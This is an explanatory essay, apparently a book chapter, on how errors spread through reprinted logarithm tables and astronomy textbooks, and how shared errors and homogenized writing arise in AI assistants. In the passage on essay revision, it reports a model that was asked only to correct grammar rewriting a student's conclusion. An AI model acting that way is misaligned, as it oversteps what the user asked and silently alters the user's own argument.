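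Having two people calculate the same figures separately usually helped prevent errors, but it could fail. The Astronomical Society of London published a star catalogue for which two people had worked out the positions separately, and W. S. Stratford had then carefully compared the results. The astronomer Francis Baily later noticed that the right ascension of the star χ Cephei, the equivalent of longitude on the sky, was wrong. Both calculators had arrived at the same wrong figure. Baily redid the calculation to find the mistake and got that figure too. He noticed only by accident, when he went over it again, that he had made the same mistake.

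Lardner wrote that Gaspard de Prony, who directed a team of nearly a hundred calculators for the French government in the 1790s, had often seen three or more people return the same wrong answer. Lardner gives no details, whereas the story of χ Cephei comes from Baily's own account in the Society's *Memoirs*. Lardner also doesn't explain why people made the same errors. One likely reason is that they used the same method on the same starting figures, so they met the same awkward step. The errors in Taylor's table also suggest this, since nearly all of them came from a single operation.

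### What agreement between tables is worth

Lardner concluded that agreement between tables is not decisive proof that they are right, even when nobody has copied. If each of n tables has a chance p of being wrong at a given place, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong there is pⁿ. With p = 0.01 and three tables, that is one in a million. If all three copied the same source, the chance stays at one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as high.

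This also explains why Babbage felt so sure about the Chinese tables. If a wrong digit is equally likely to be any of the nine possible ones, the chance that an independent table has one particular wrong digit at one particular place is 0.01 divided by 9, or about one in 900. If the six errors are also unconnected, the chance of repeating all of them is about two in a billion billion. The χ Cephei case shows that some mistakes are much more likely than others, so the true chance would be higher, but copying would still be by far the better explanation.

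Most real cases lie between complete independence and outright copying. Statisticians describe them with the correlation r between the errors of two sources. It is 0 if an error in one is no guide to errors in the other, and 1 if they always go wrong together. An independent witness is a source whose errors are not caused by those of the sources it is compared with. If every pair among n tables has the same correlation, together they are worth about

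n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent witnesses. The formula comes from averaging. When people average n independent measurements, their errors partly cancel, and the variance (a measure of the spread of the error) falls to 1/n of its original size. Correlated errors cancel less well, which makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would otherwise be. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent measurements that would do equally well.

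For three tables, the effective number of witnesses is 3 if r is 0, 1.5 if r is 0.5, and 1 if r is 1. Suppose p is 0.01 and there is an even chance that all three tables copied one source or that they were independent, which makes r 0.5. If one table is wrong at some place, the chance that another is wrong there too is about 50%, compared with 1% for independent tables. The chance that all three are wrong is about one in 200. A reader who wrongly assumes independence would put it at one in a million, underestimating the risk 5,000-fold. The effective number of witnesses should not replace n in pⁿ, because that would give one in a thousand, which is still too low. It describes how much an average gains from extra sources and is only a rough guide for a right-or-wrong question.

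For the twenty tables with Vlacq's six errors, r at those six places is 1, and the formula gives 20 / (1 + 19), or one witness. Across the whole tables, the correlation was lower because each printer added his own mistakes. In the Chinese set, for example, the last number in the first volume should be 50,100 but appears as 50,000. With r at 0.9, the twenty tables would count as 1.1 witnesses, and with r at 0.5, as 1.9. Collecting more copies would hardly have helped, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when r is 0.5.

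One fresh calculation would have been more useful than all the reprints. The French government's team had made one, but its tables stayed in manuscript. In 1874, almost 250 years after Vlacq published, Sang had not heard of anyone using the manuscript tables to check the printed ones.

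## How errors spread through AI assistants

Printers repeated Vlacq's errors because they copied his table or a copy of it. AI assistants don't normally copy each other's answers, but they can share a mistake because companies train them on much of the same text and let them search the same web. Researchers have traced one such mistake almost to its source.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

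The phrase is nonsense. Bacteriologists call a cell vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant, but no kind of microscopy is vegetative. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* and commented on it that November on PubPeer, a website where people discuss flaws in published papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that he also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found the phrase in several more papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

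Magazinov guessed that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appeared in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested this idea. They found two papers from the 1950s with this scanning fault and gave language models snippets of them to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team concluded that the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that OpenAI had named as a source for GPT-3.

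The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" also appears in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so Snoswell and colleagues attribute these cases to mistranslation. One later correction fits that explanation, because the publisher MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy".

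The scanned pages show how the phrase could have formed, and the tests are good evidence that GPT-3 had learned it. It is much less clear that models then put it into published papers. The paper the chemist noticed came out before ChatGPT and matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship, so a mistranslation that fraudsters reused would explain the phrase equally well. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, but neither Retraction Watch nor Snoswell and colleagues show that any particular author got it from a model.

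Babbage took shared errors as proof that the Chinese tables came from Vlacq, but the same error can arise independently. This phrase probably arose twice, once in scanning and once in translation. Babbage's six shared errors were far stronger evidence than one.

### How assistants come to share a mistake

A single bad scan can end up in several companies' training data because they train on the same archive. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) describes Common Crawl as the largest free collection of web pages and notes that it often makes up a large part of a model's training text.

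Companies also train models on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. A model can inherit a mistake this way without being trained on the page it came from, which makes the source harder to identify, as Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out. Outsiders usually can't tell which models are related, but shared errors sometimes suggest a connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

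Two assistants whose training has nothing in common can still repeat the same mistake if they read the same web page. Google's AI answers once recommended putting glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a joke on Reddit. Google builds those answers partly from search results, so the joke may have come from a search rather than from training. Publishing a correction on the web doesn't reliably solve the problem. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked several assistants about false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about it.

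### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured how often AI models make the same errors. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both had got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option. Including every question would have made two accurate models seem alike simply because both were usually right.

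On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong guesses would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random wrong guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

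Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, however, because writers of multiple-choice tests choose wrong options that look plausible. Students who don't know the answer often pick the same wrong option too, so some of the models' agreement comes from the questions and not from anything the models share.

A more recent test suggests that a vote among models can be of little help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

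Many errors are specific to one model. AI models writing code in the programming language Rust sometimes refer to parts of software libraries that do not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the invented modules (named sections of a library) appeared in the output of more than one model, but only 25% of the other invented items did.

How developers build models also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared votes by groups of models that seemed to have been made in very different ways with votes by equally capable but less varied groups. The more varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. Their error rate was 3.2% instead of 4.6% on one test, but only slightly lower on another, at 7.8% instead of 8.0%.

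### Asking three assistants

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer may put the same question to two others. The formula for logarithm tables, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives a rough idea of how much the extra answers are worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs for which they had a trusted answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Three answers are then worth

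3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent witnesses. Choosing assistants from different companies barely helped. In a wider comparison of six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Other studies found different correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and found an average correlation of 0.39. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events and found a correlation of 0.77. For repeated answers from a single model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97.

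| Study | Task | Error correlation | Worth of three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Which of two responses is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | Forecasts of events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* | The same question to one model | 0.53 to 0.97 | 1.5 to 1.0 |

Spiro's figure probably makes the models look more alike than they are. He defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something happens that every forecaster thought unlikely, they all have large errors in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

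Mistakes in the answer key can also distort the other figures, because every model that gives the right answer then appears to make the same error. This matters more for good models because they make fewer real mistakes. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the "errors" he counted may be reasonable minority views.

As with the tables, the formula does not give the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong. Suppose each is wrong 8% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.08³ of the questions, about one in 2,000, and a unanimous answer would be wrong about 0.07% of the time. Now suppose that they behave like copies of one source 56% of the time and independently otherwise, which makes r 0.56. All three are then wrong on

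0.56 × 0.08 + 0.44 × 0.08³ ≈ 0.045

or 4.5% of the questions, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 5% of the time. Asking two more assistants has cut the risk only from 8% to 5%. If the errors overlapped in a less all-or-nothing way, the risk would be nearer 4%. Disagreement is more useful to the user. In this example, at least one of the other two assistants contradicts the first on about half of the questions it gets wrong, which gives the user a reason to check.

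Kohli found the same weakness in unanimous answers. His nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent models of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%.

Adding a more independent model to a group doesn't help much if that model is often wrong. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

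### How often assistants are wrong

The largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it had not made, were the most common, affecting 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

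The 45% is therefore not the share of false answers. Broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, so they have a motive to judge harshly, though their journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their work. ASIS International reports that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the later one.

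Tests of newer assistants have had mixed results. The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) found that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that make conspiracy theories seem more respectable.

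The error rate of AI assistants depends on how hard the question is, whether the assistant searches, and what counts as an error. The best model in the Colombian test got almost one legal question in ten wrong, but an assistant asked for the capital of France will almost always answer correctly.

### Invented references in published papers

References are easier to check than news stories because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Models can produce a convincing title, author list and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave.

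Some invented references end up in print. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two largest studies. One, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The other, by Zhao and colleagues, estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the *Lancet* study counted cases it had identified in one field while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total across several, but both studies found a steep rise.

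Computer science papers also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Its team started with 464 suspicious references from many venues and confirmed only 30 after checking by hand, so automatic searches alone would have greatly overstated the problem.

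The evidence that AI caused the rise in invented references is indirect but fairly strong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that invented references were more common in manuscripts with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing and in papers by one author or a small team. They are less common in published papers than in direct tests of AI, which suggests that authors find most references themselves or remove the invented ones before publication.

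An invented reference usually begins as one model's error in one conversation. Once a journal publishes it, other authors can copy it and companies can collect it as training text, so it can spread like a printer's mistake.

### Training on AI text

Some researchers worried that AI text on the web would make later models steadily worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produced nonsense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this model collapse and says it is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

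However, companies can keep the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not happen if each generation adds synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a model estimates one number, such as the average height of a population, from a sample, and the error of its estimate has a variance of 1. The model then produces a new sample of the same size, centred on its own estimate, for the next model to learn from. If every model learns only from the newest sample, each adds a fresh error to the last, and the variance after ten generations is 10. If every model learns from all the samples so far, the tenth is only a tenth of the total, so its error shifts the estimate by a tenth and adds only 1/100 to the variance. After ten generations the variance is

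1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

and it never passes 1.65, however many generations follow.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists as long as some lasting share of the training data is synthetic. This can be consistent with the previous result, because the paper tests whether synthetic data is as good as real data, not whether models keep getting worse. It compares a mixture of the two with the same total amount of real data. In the height example, ten real samples would have given a variance of 0.1, so the model that learned from one real sample and nine synthetic ones is about fifteen times worse.

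Keeping the original data does not correct its mistakes. In the example, the error in the first sample stays in every later estimate at full size, much as Vlacq's errors stayed in tables for two centuries. New real data would reduce the error. Synthetic data that has been checked against the world, such as a computer-verified proof, can also reduce it, because the check adds information the model did not have.

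### Rare errors and updates

Many of an assistant's errors are harder to notice than a printer's. Anyone who opened a Wicked Bible at the right page could see the mistake. If an assistant gives the wrong drug dose once in 10,000 answers and a million people ask, about 100 of them will get the wrong dose, but a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the error depends on something the assistant has stored about one user, a tester with another account may never see it.

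A company can remove an error from all later answers by changing the system, but it first has to know the error exists. Testing models with snippets of old papers, as Snoswell and colleagues did, works only for mistakes that someone already suspects. Even a known error is hard to remove, because a filter that deletes every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" also deletes the articles that explain why the phrase is wrong.

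Updating a model also does not change published papers, whether or not an assistant helped write them. Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had noticed. Elsevier, which had published the phrase in a 2024 paper, at first defended it as a way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. Elsevier later issued a correction.

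## What print made uniform and what it made more varied

Vlacq's errors spread because printers in many cities reprinted one table. Reprinting also increased the overlap in what students across Europe read. The best measurements of this come from introductory astronomy.

Between 1472 and 1650, printers in about 40 cities issued 359 editions of textbooks built around the *Sphere*, a short introduction to astronomy that Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote in thirteenth-century Paris. The *Sphere* places the Earth at the centre of the universe and involves almost no calculation. Nearly every European university taught from it. Researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin have collected one copy of each edition, about 76,000 pages in all. If printers made about 1,000 copies of each edition, they produced some 350,000 books.

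### How the researchers compared the books

Printers usually added other texts to Sacrobosco's, such as commentaries, poems, letters and whole treatises. *The Emergence of Epistemic Communities in the Sphaera Corpus* (Valleriani, Kräutli and colleagues, 2019) divides the books into "text parts", passages of at least a paragraph that cover a subject completely. It identifies 563 of these, of which printers reused 239 in a later year. One of the reused parts is a 1531 letter in which Philipp Melanchthon, Martin Luther's colleague at the University of Wittenberg, defended the teaching of astrology. Printers reused it 64 times.

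The team then linked each book to every later book that contained, translated or commented on one of the same texts. They measured a book's influence as the share of all later books it was linked to. A Venice edition of 1488 was linked to about 55% of later books, compared with about 15% for earlier editions.

A link between two books is weaker evidence of copying than the term suggests. Zamani, Tejedor and colleagues extended the network in *Evolution and transformation of early modern cosmological knowledge* (2020) and counted 23,586 links. In 15,326 of these, the two books had different commentaries on the same work, and the commentators may have disagreed about it. Another 124 books cover much the same subjects as Sacrobosco's text, in much the same order, without reprinting it or commenting on it directly.

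### How Wittenberg came to set the model

Before 1531, printers mostly reused texts already published in their own city. Afterwards they borrowed much more from other cities, according to *La dinamica di diffusione del sapere astronomico e l’agenda di ricerca*, a study by Valleriani, Zamani and El-Hajj of how Copernicus's work was received. Growing output explains only part of the change, because output did not peak until about 1560. The researchers have found no convincing reason for the sudden change, though they think that expanding trade between printers may have contributed.

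Many of the borrowed texts came from Wittenberg, the small Saxon town at the centre of the Reformation. Its printers did not issue a *Sphere* until 1531, but only Venice and Paris produced more editions over the whole period. Protestant leaders had ordered printers from nearby towns, especially Leipzig, to move to Wittenberg, and Melanchthon was promoting astronomy among students.

The Wittenberg printer Joseph Klug produced the two editions that others imitated most. His 1531 book combined Sacrobosco's text with Melanchthon's letter, a short poem by Melanchthon, and a chapter by the fifteenth-century astronomer Regiomontanus. In 1538 he kept the three additions but replaced Sacrobosco's text with a version that an unnamed editor had expanded and that still carried Sacrobosco's name. He also added a guide to calculating the church calendar, a poem for memorizing feast days, and a chapter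 by the ninth-century astronomer al-Farghani. The 1538 edition is linked to 59% of later books, the highest share of any leading edition.

Much of this material was decades or centuries old, and only the selection was new. Valleriani and colleagues conclude that publishers did more than authors to change what students learned. *Publishing Sacrobosco’s De sphaera in Early Modern Europe*, a collection of studies of the book trade, likewise credits publishers and booksellers with a large part in making astronomy teaching uniform. Klug's books were small and therefore cheap enough for students. Printers in the Catholic cities of Venice, Paris and Antwerp copied the formula, probably because they expected their customers to want it.

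Among the books that followed the 1538 model, 49 text parts appeared 419 times, an average of between eight and nine times each. In the older tradition that began in Venice in 1488, 128 text parts appeared 411 times, an average of about three times each. But the older tradition continued, and several kinds of textbook competed for the rest of the century. So students in different cities came to share more texts while publishers offered more kinds of book. These changes began almost sixty years after the first printed *Sphere*, which suggests that they depended on Wittenberg's teachers and printers as well as on the press.

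### Which cities printed the same tables

The textbooks also contain about 10,000 pages of numerical tables. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, trained software to recognize the digits on these pages and count how often each pair, from 00 to 99, appeared. The researchers then grouped pages with similar counts and measured the variety of each city's tables by their entropy. If a share pᵢ of a city's pages falls into group i, the entropy is

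H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A city that printed only one kind of table scores 0, and a city that divided its pages equally among eight kinds scores 3.

Wittenberg's score was low, presumably because the authorities there controlled scientific teaching. Frankfurt's was also low, because 13 of its 17 editions were reprints of just two. An earlier version of the study, *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023), contrasts Wittenberg with Venice, whose printers supplied many markets and issued a wide variety of tables.

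Entropy for the whole collection fell between 1540 and 1560, but the drop disappeared when the team left out one group of tables from books by Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, whose works appeared in many editions within a few years. The tables are therefore good evidence that some cities printed a narrow range, but much weaker evidence that Europe as a whole was converging.

### Why the textbooks ignored Copernicus

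Textbooks were already spreading faster between cities by 1543, when Copernicus's sun-centred theory appeared in print. Valleriani and colleagues report that a century later only a couple of textbook editions named him, and none explained his system even as a hypothesis.

They think teachers ignored Copernicus because his theory did not serve their purpose. Melanchthon wanted students to use astronomy to reconstruct ancient history. Greek and Roman writers often mentioned which stars appeared at dusk on the day of an event, so a reader who could calculate when those stars appeared at dusk could work out the date. Rheticus, who began the *Opus Palatinum*, belonged to Melanchthon's circle and arranged for the publication of Copernicus's book. In the same year he published an anonymous guide to this dating method, which had far more influence on basic teaching than Copernicus's book did.

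The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it partly reflects how the researchers chose the books. They looked for textbooks based on an Earth-centred text, so a teacher who preferred Copernicus may have used a book outside the collection. Eberle and colleagues also left open the possibility that students had not learned enough mathematics to follow Copernicus.

Even a complete collection would not show what readers believed. Printers who reused a text probably expected it to sell, but a student could own it without reading or accepting it. Commentators sometimes criticized the text they were explaining, and a lecturer could do the same aloud. The researchers also lack systematic figures for print runs, so a text in ten small editions may have reached fewer students than a text in one large edition.

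The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin argued that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories, because early printers copied old texts faster than new ones. Eisenstein replied that the many old texts in print might have helped scholars form the new theories. Both views can be right, since a few specialists could work out a theory long before textbooks adopted it.

### Images, reference books and spelling

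Standardization is the spread of one version of a text, image, spelling or method in place of many local ones. Eisenstein thought historians underrated it because they focused on corrections to texts. She was more interested in maps, diagrams, calendars, dictionaries, and notation for music and mathematics. A scribe could copy a sentence fairly accurately, but a drawing of a coastline or plant changed a little each time somebody copied it. A printer could use a woodcut to put the same picture in every copy.

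Printing many copies of an image did not make it accurate. Early printers reproduced maps based on the second-century geographer Ptolemy alongside medieval world maps, while sailors had more accurate charts that few other people had seen. Eisenstein argued that printing so much conflicting material encouraged scholars to resolve the contradictions.

Printers also had to choose among forms of a language. In 1490 the English printer William Caxton complained that some of his countrymen said "egges" and others "eyren", and he wondered which to print. Printed dictionaries and grammars later gave readers in different places the same rules. Eisenstein noted that even handwriting became more regular, because sixteenth-century writing manuals removed scribes' individual quirks. She offered these ideas as conjectures, and they are harder to test than the spread of a table.

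In the astronomy textbooks, one standard spread without replacing another. Ancient geographers divided the world they thought habitable, from North Africa to about the latitude of Paris, into seven climate zones according to the length of the longest day. European voyages then showed that people lived far beyond those limits, and textbook writers introduced a table of 24 zones reaching from the equator to the polar circle.

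Eberle and colleagues traced both versions through the collection. The 24-zone table was most common when printers issued it in the same books as the seven-zone table, though the researchers had expected it to displace the older one. They concluded that the new scheme succeeded largely because of its connection with the old one. A third version, with nine zones, extended the ancient scheme just far enough north to include Wittenberg, but it never spread widely.

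### More books on each shelf

Readers who found both tables in one book could compare them. Eisenstein saw the same change across whole libraries. A scholar who had once travelled to consult different manuscripts could now buy printed copies and compare them at home. Scholars spent less time writing notes on a single text and more time checking one book against another. Books also brought together the work of different trades. In the anatomist Vesalius's work, for instance, the woodcuts were sometimes more accurate than the text beside them.

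This wider reading exposed people to many errors. In 1463 Marsilio Ficino translated a set of writings that scholars attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage, and printers issued fifteen editions before 1500. Isaac Casaubon showed only in the early seventeenth century that the writings dated from the third century AD. Printers also reproduced Egyptian hieroglyphs more than three centuries before anybody could read them, so scholars and mystics could invent meanings for them. Craft manuals appeared beside books of magic, and Eisenstein thought that few readers could tell them apart.

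Other readers came to own a narrower range of books. Bibles, catechisms and religious tracts became cheap enough to fill a household's bookcase and leave room for nothing else. Eisenstein therefore thought that printing could intensify both religious devotion and worldly interests. An average across all readers would hide this, because scholars read more widely while devout households read more narrowly.

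### Individual range and overlap between people

Eisenstein distinguished between giving one reader access to many texts and bringing many minds to bear on one text. The difference matters for any claim that a technology makes people more alike, because individual range (how many different sources or ideas one person encounters) can rise together with overlap (the share that two people have in common). Neither measures the total number of works that people can find.

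Suppose ten towns each have five manuscripts, all of different works, so 50 works are in circulation. Printed books then replace the manuscripts, and every town has the same 20 titles. Each reader can now choose from 20 works instead of five, but the towns' collections are identical and only 20 works remain in circulation.

The total depends on how many of the 20 titles are the same everywhere. If c titles are in every town and the other 20 − c are in one town only, the number of works in circulation is

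c + 10(20 − c) = 200 − 9c

| | Works in each town | Shared by all towns | Overlap between towns | Works in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Print, same titles everywhere | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Print, three local titles per town | 20 | 17 | 85% | 47 |
| Print, four local titles per town | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56 |
| Print, ten local titles per town | 20 | 10 | 50% | 110 |

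Once each town has at least four titles of its own, there are more distinct works in total than before, even though two towns can share 80% of their books. The example also assumes that the manuscripts disappear at once. If the towns kept them, the total could not fall below 50 until people lost or discarded some.

The astronomy textbooks look more like the lower rows of the table than the one with complete overlap. Overlap rose after 1531 as printers borrowed from other cities. Individual range probably rose too, because the books came to hold more texts. The number of new texts also grew, peaking in 1540, and more than half of all the text parts never reappeared in a later year. Nobody can fill in the manuscript row for astronomy because there is no census of the handwritten copies. Sacrobosco's text was standard across Europe before anyone printed it, so overlap among students may have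 been high from the start.

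## Whether AI assistants make writing and beliefs more alike

Nobody can say how much print increased the overlap in what astronomy students read, because nobody counted the manuscripts they used before. Researchers who ask whether AI assistants make people's work more alike have a similar problem, because they need to know how alike it would be without assistants. For writing, they can find out by giving an assistant to half of a group and comparing the results. They can't run that experiment on a whole society's beliefs, so the evidence is thinner for what people say and believe than for what they write.

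### What the models write

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides the best-known evidence about the models themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as asking for a slogan or a metaphor. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, asking each model 50 times per request, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models of the Chinese Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

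These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. The only comparison in *Artificial Hivemind* is with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will resemble each other more than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So some of the similarity is real, but less than it first appears.

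The two teams' results are closer on one example. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. In a set of answers from 43 of the models Jiang and colleagues studied, 90.2% made the same comparison. If two people each took one random answer from the 15 models, the chance that both got a river would be about two in three.

People have also compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The models may be copying this habit faithfully or exaggerating it, and neither team has the human answers needed to tell which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid volunteers online, but gave up on the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

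### What people write with an assistant

Experiments on writing have compared people who used a model with people who did not. Later work often returns to a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which gave some writers story ideas from a model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarizes the result as individual stories getting better but also becoming more alike. An earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He found a similar loss of variety in argumentative essays that people wrote with a model. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety was visible only when the whole set was compared.

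Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied whether AI suggestions move Indians' writing towards Americans' or the reverse. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking for leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. GPT-4o most often suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

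Both the Indians and the Americans wrote faster with the suggestions. The model supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', though the Indians had to edit its suggestions more often. Essays within each country became more alike, and the Indians' essays moved towards the American style. Some Indians described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The model offered Indian examples rather than American ones once the writer had supplied some Indian context, but a writer who accepted the first suggestion never supplied that context.

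An assistant can also change what an essay argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an assistant. Heavy users produced nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. However, the heavy users chose to rely on the assistant, and people with no strong opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them.

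The same team's second test avoids that problem. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. The team gave the first drafts and the comments to three models. The students had made fairly small changes in many different directions, while the models made large changes that all went the same way, even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. When asked to correct the grammar, the model removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

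Homogenization is easier to see in a large set of essays than in a few, so an admissions officer might notice it after reading a thousand essays but would have no reason to after reading one. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a 2025 study of 2,200 college admissions essays found that each additional essay by a human added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. Changing the model's prompts and settings did not close the gap.

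### What people say and which ideas they pursue

There is far less evidence about speech. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that people are starting to use chatbots' turns of phrase when they talk. Such findings are hard to interpret, because a lecturer reading out a script that an assistant drafted would use the same phrases as one who has picked up its vocabulary. Shared words are also weak evidence of shared ideas. Printed grammars made spelling more regular, for example, but readers could still disagree about other things.

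Studies of ideas have found a similar pattern to studies of writing. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people who thought up ideas with a language model felt more productive, but as a group their ideas became more similar. In science, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that researchers who used AI published more and received three to five times as many citations, while the range of topics scientists studied narrowed. AI may not account for all of the individual gain, since ambitious researchers may also be quicker to adopt it.

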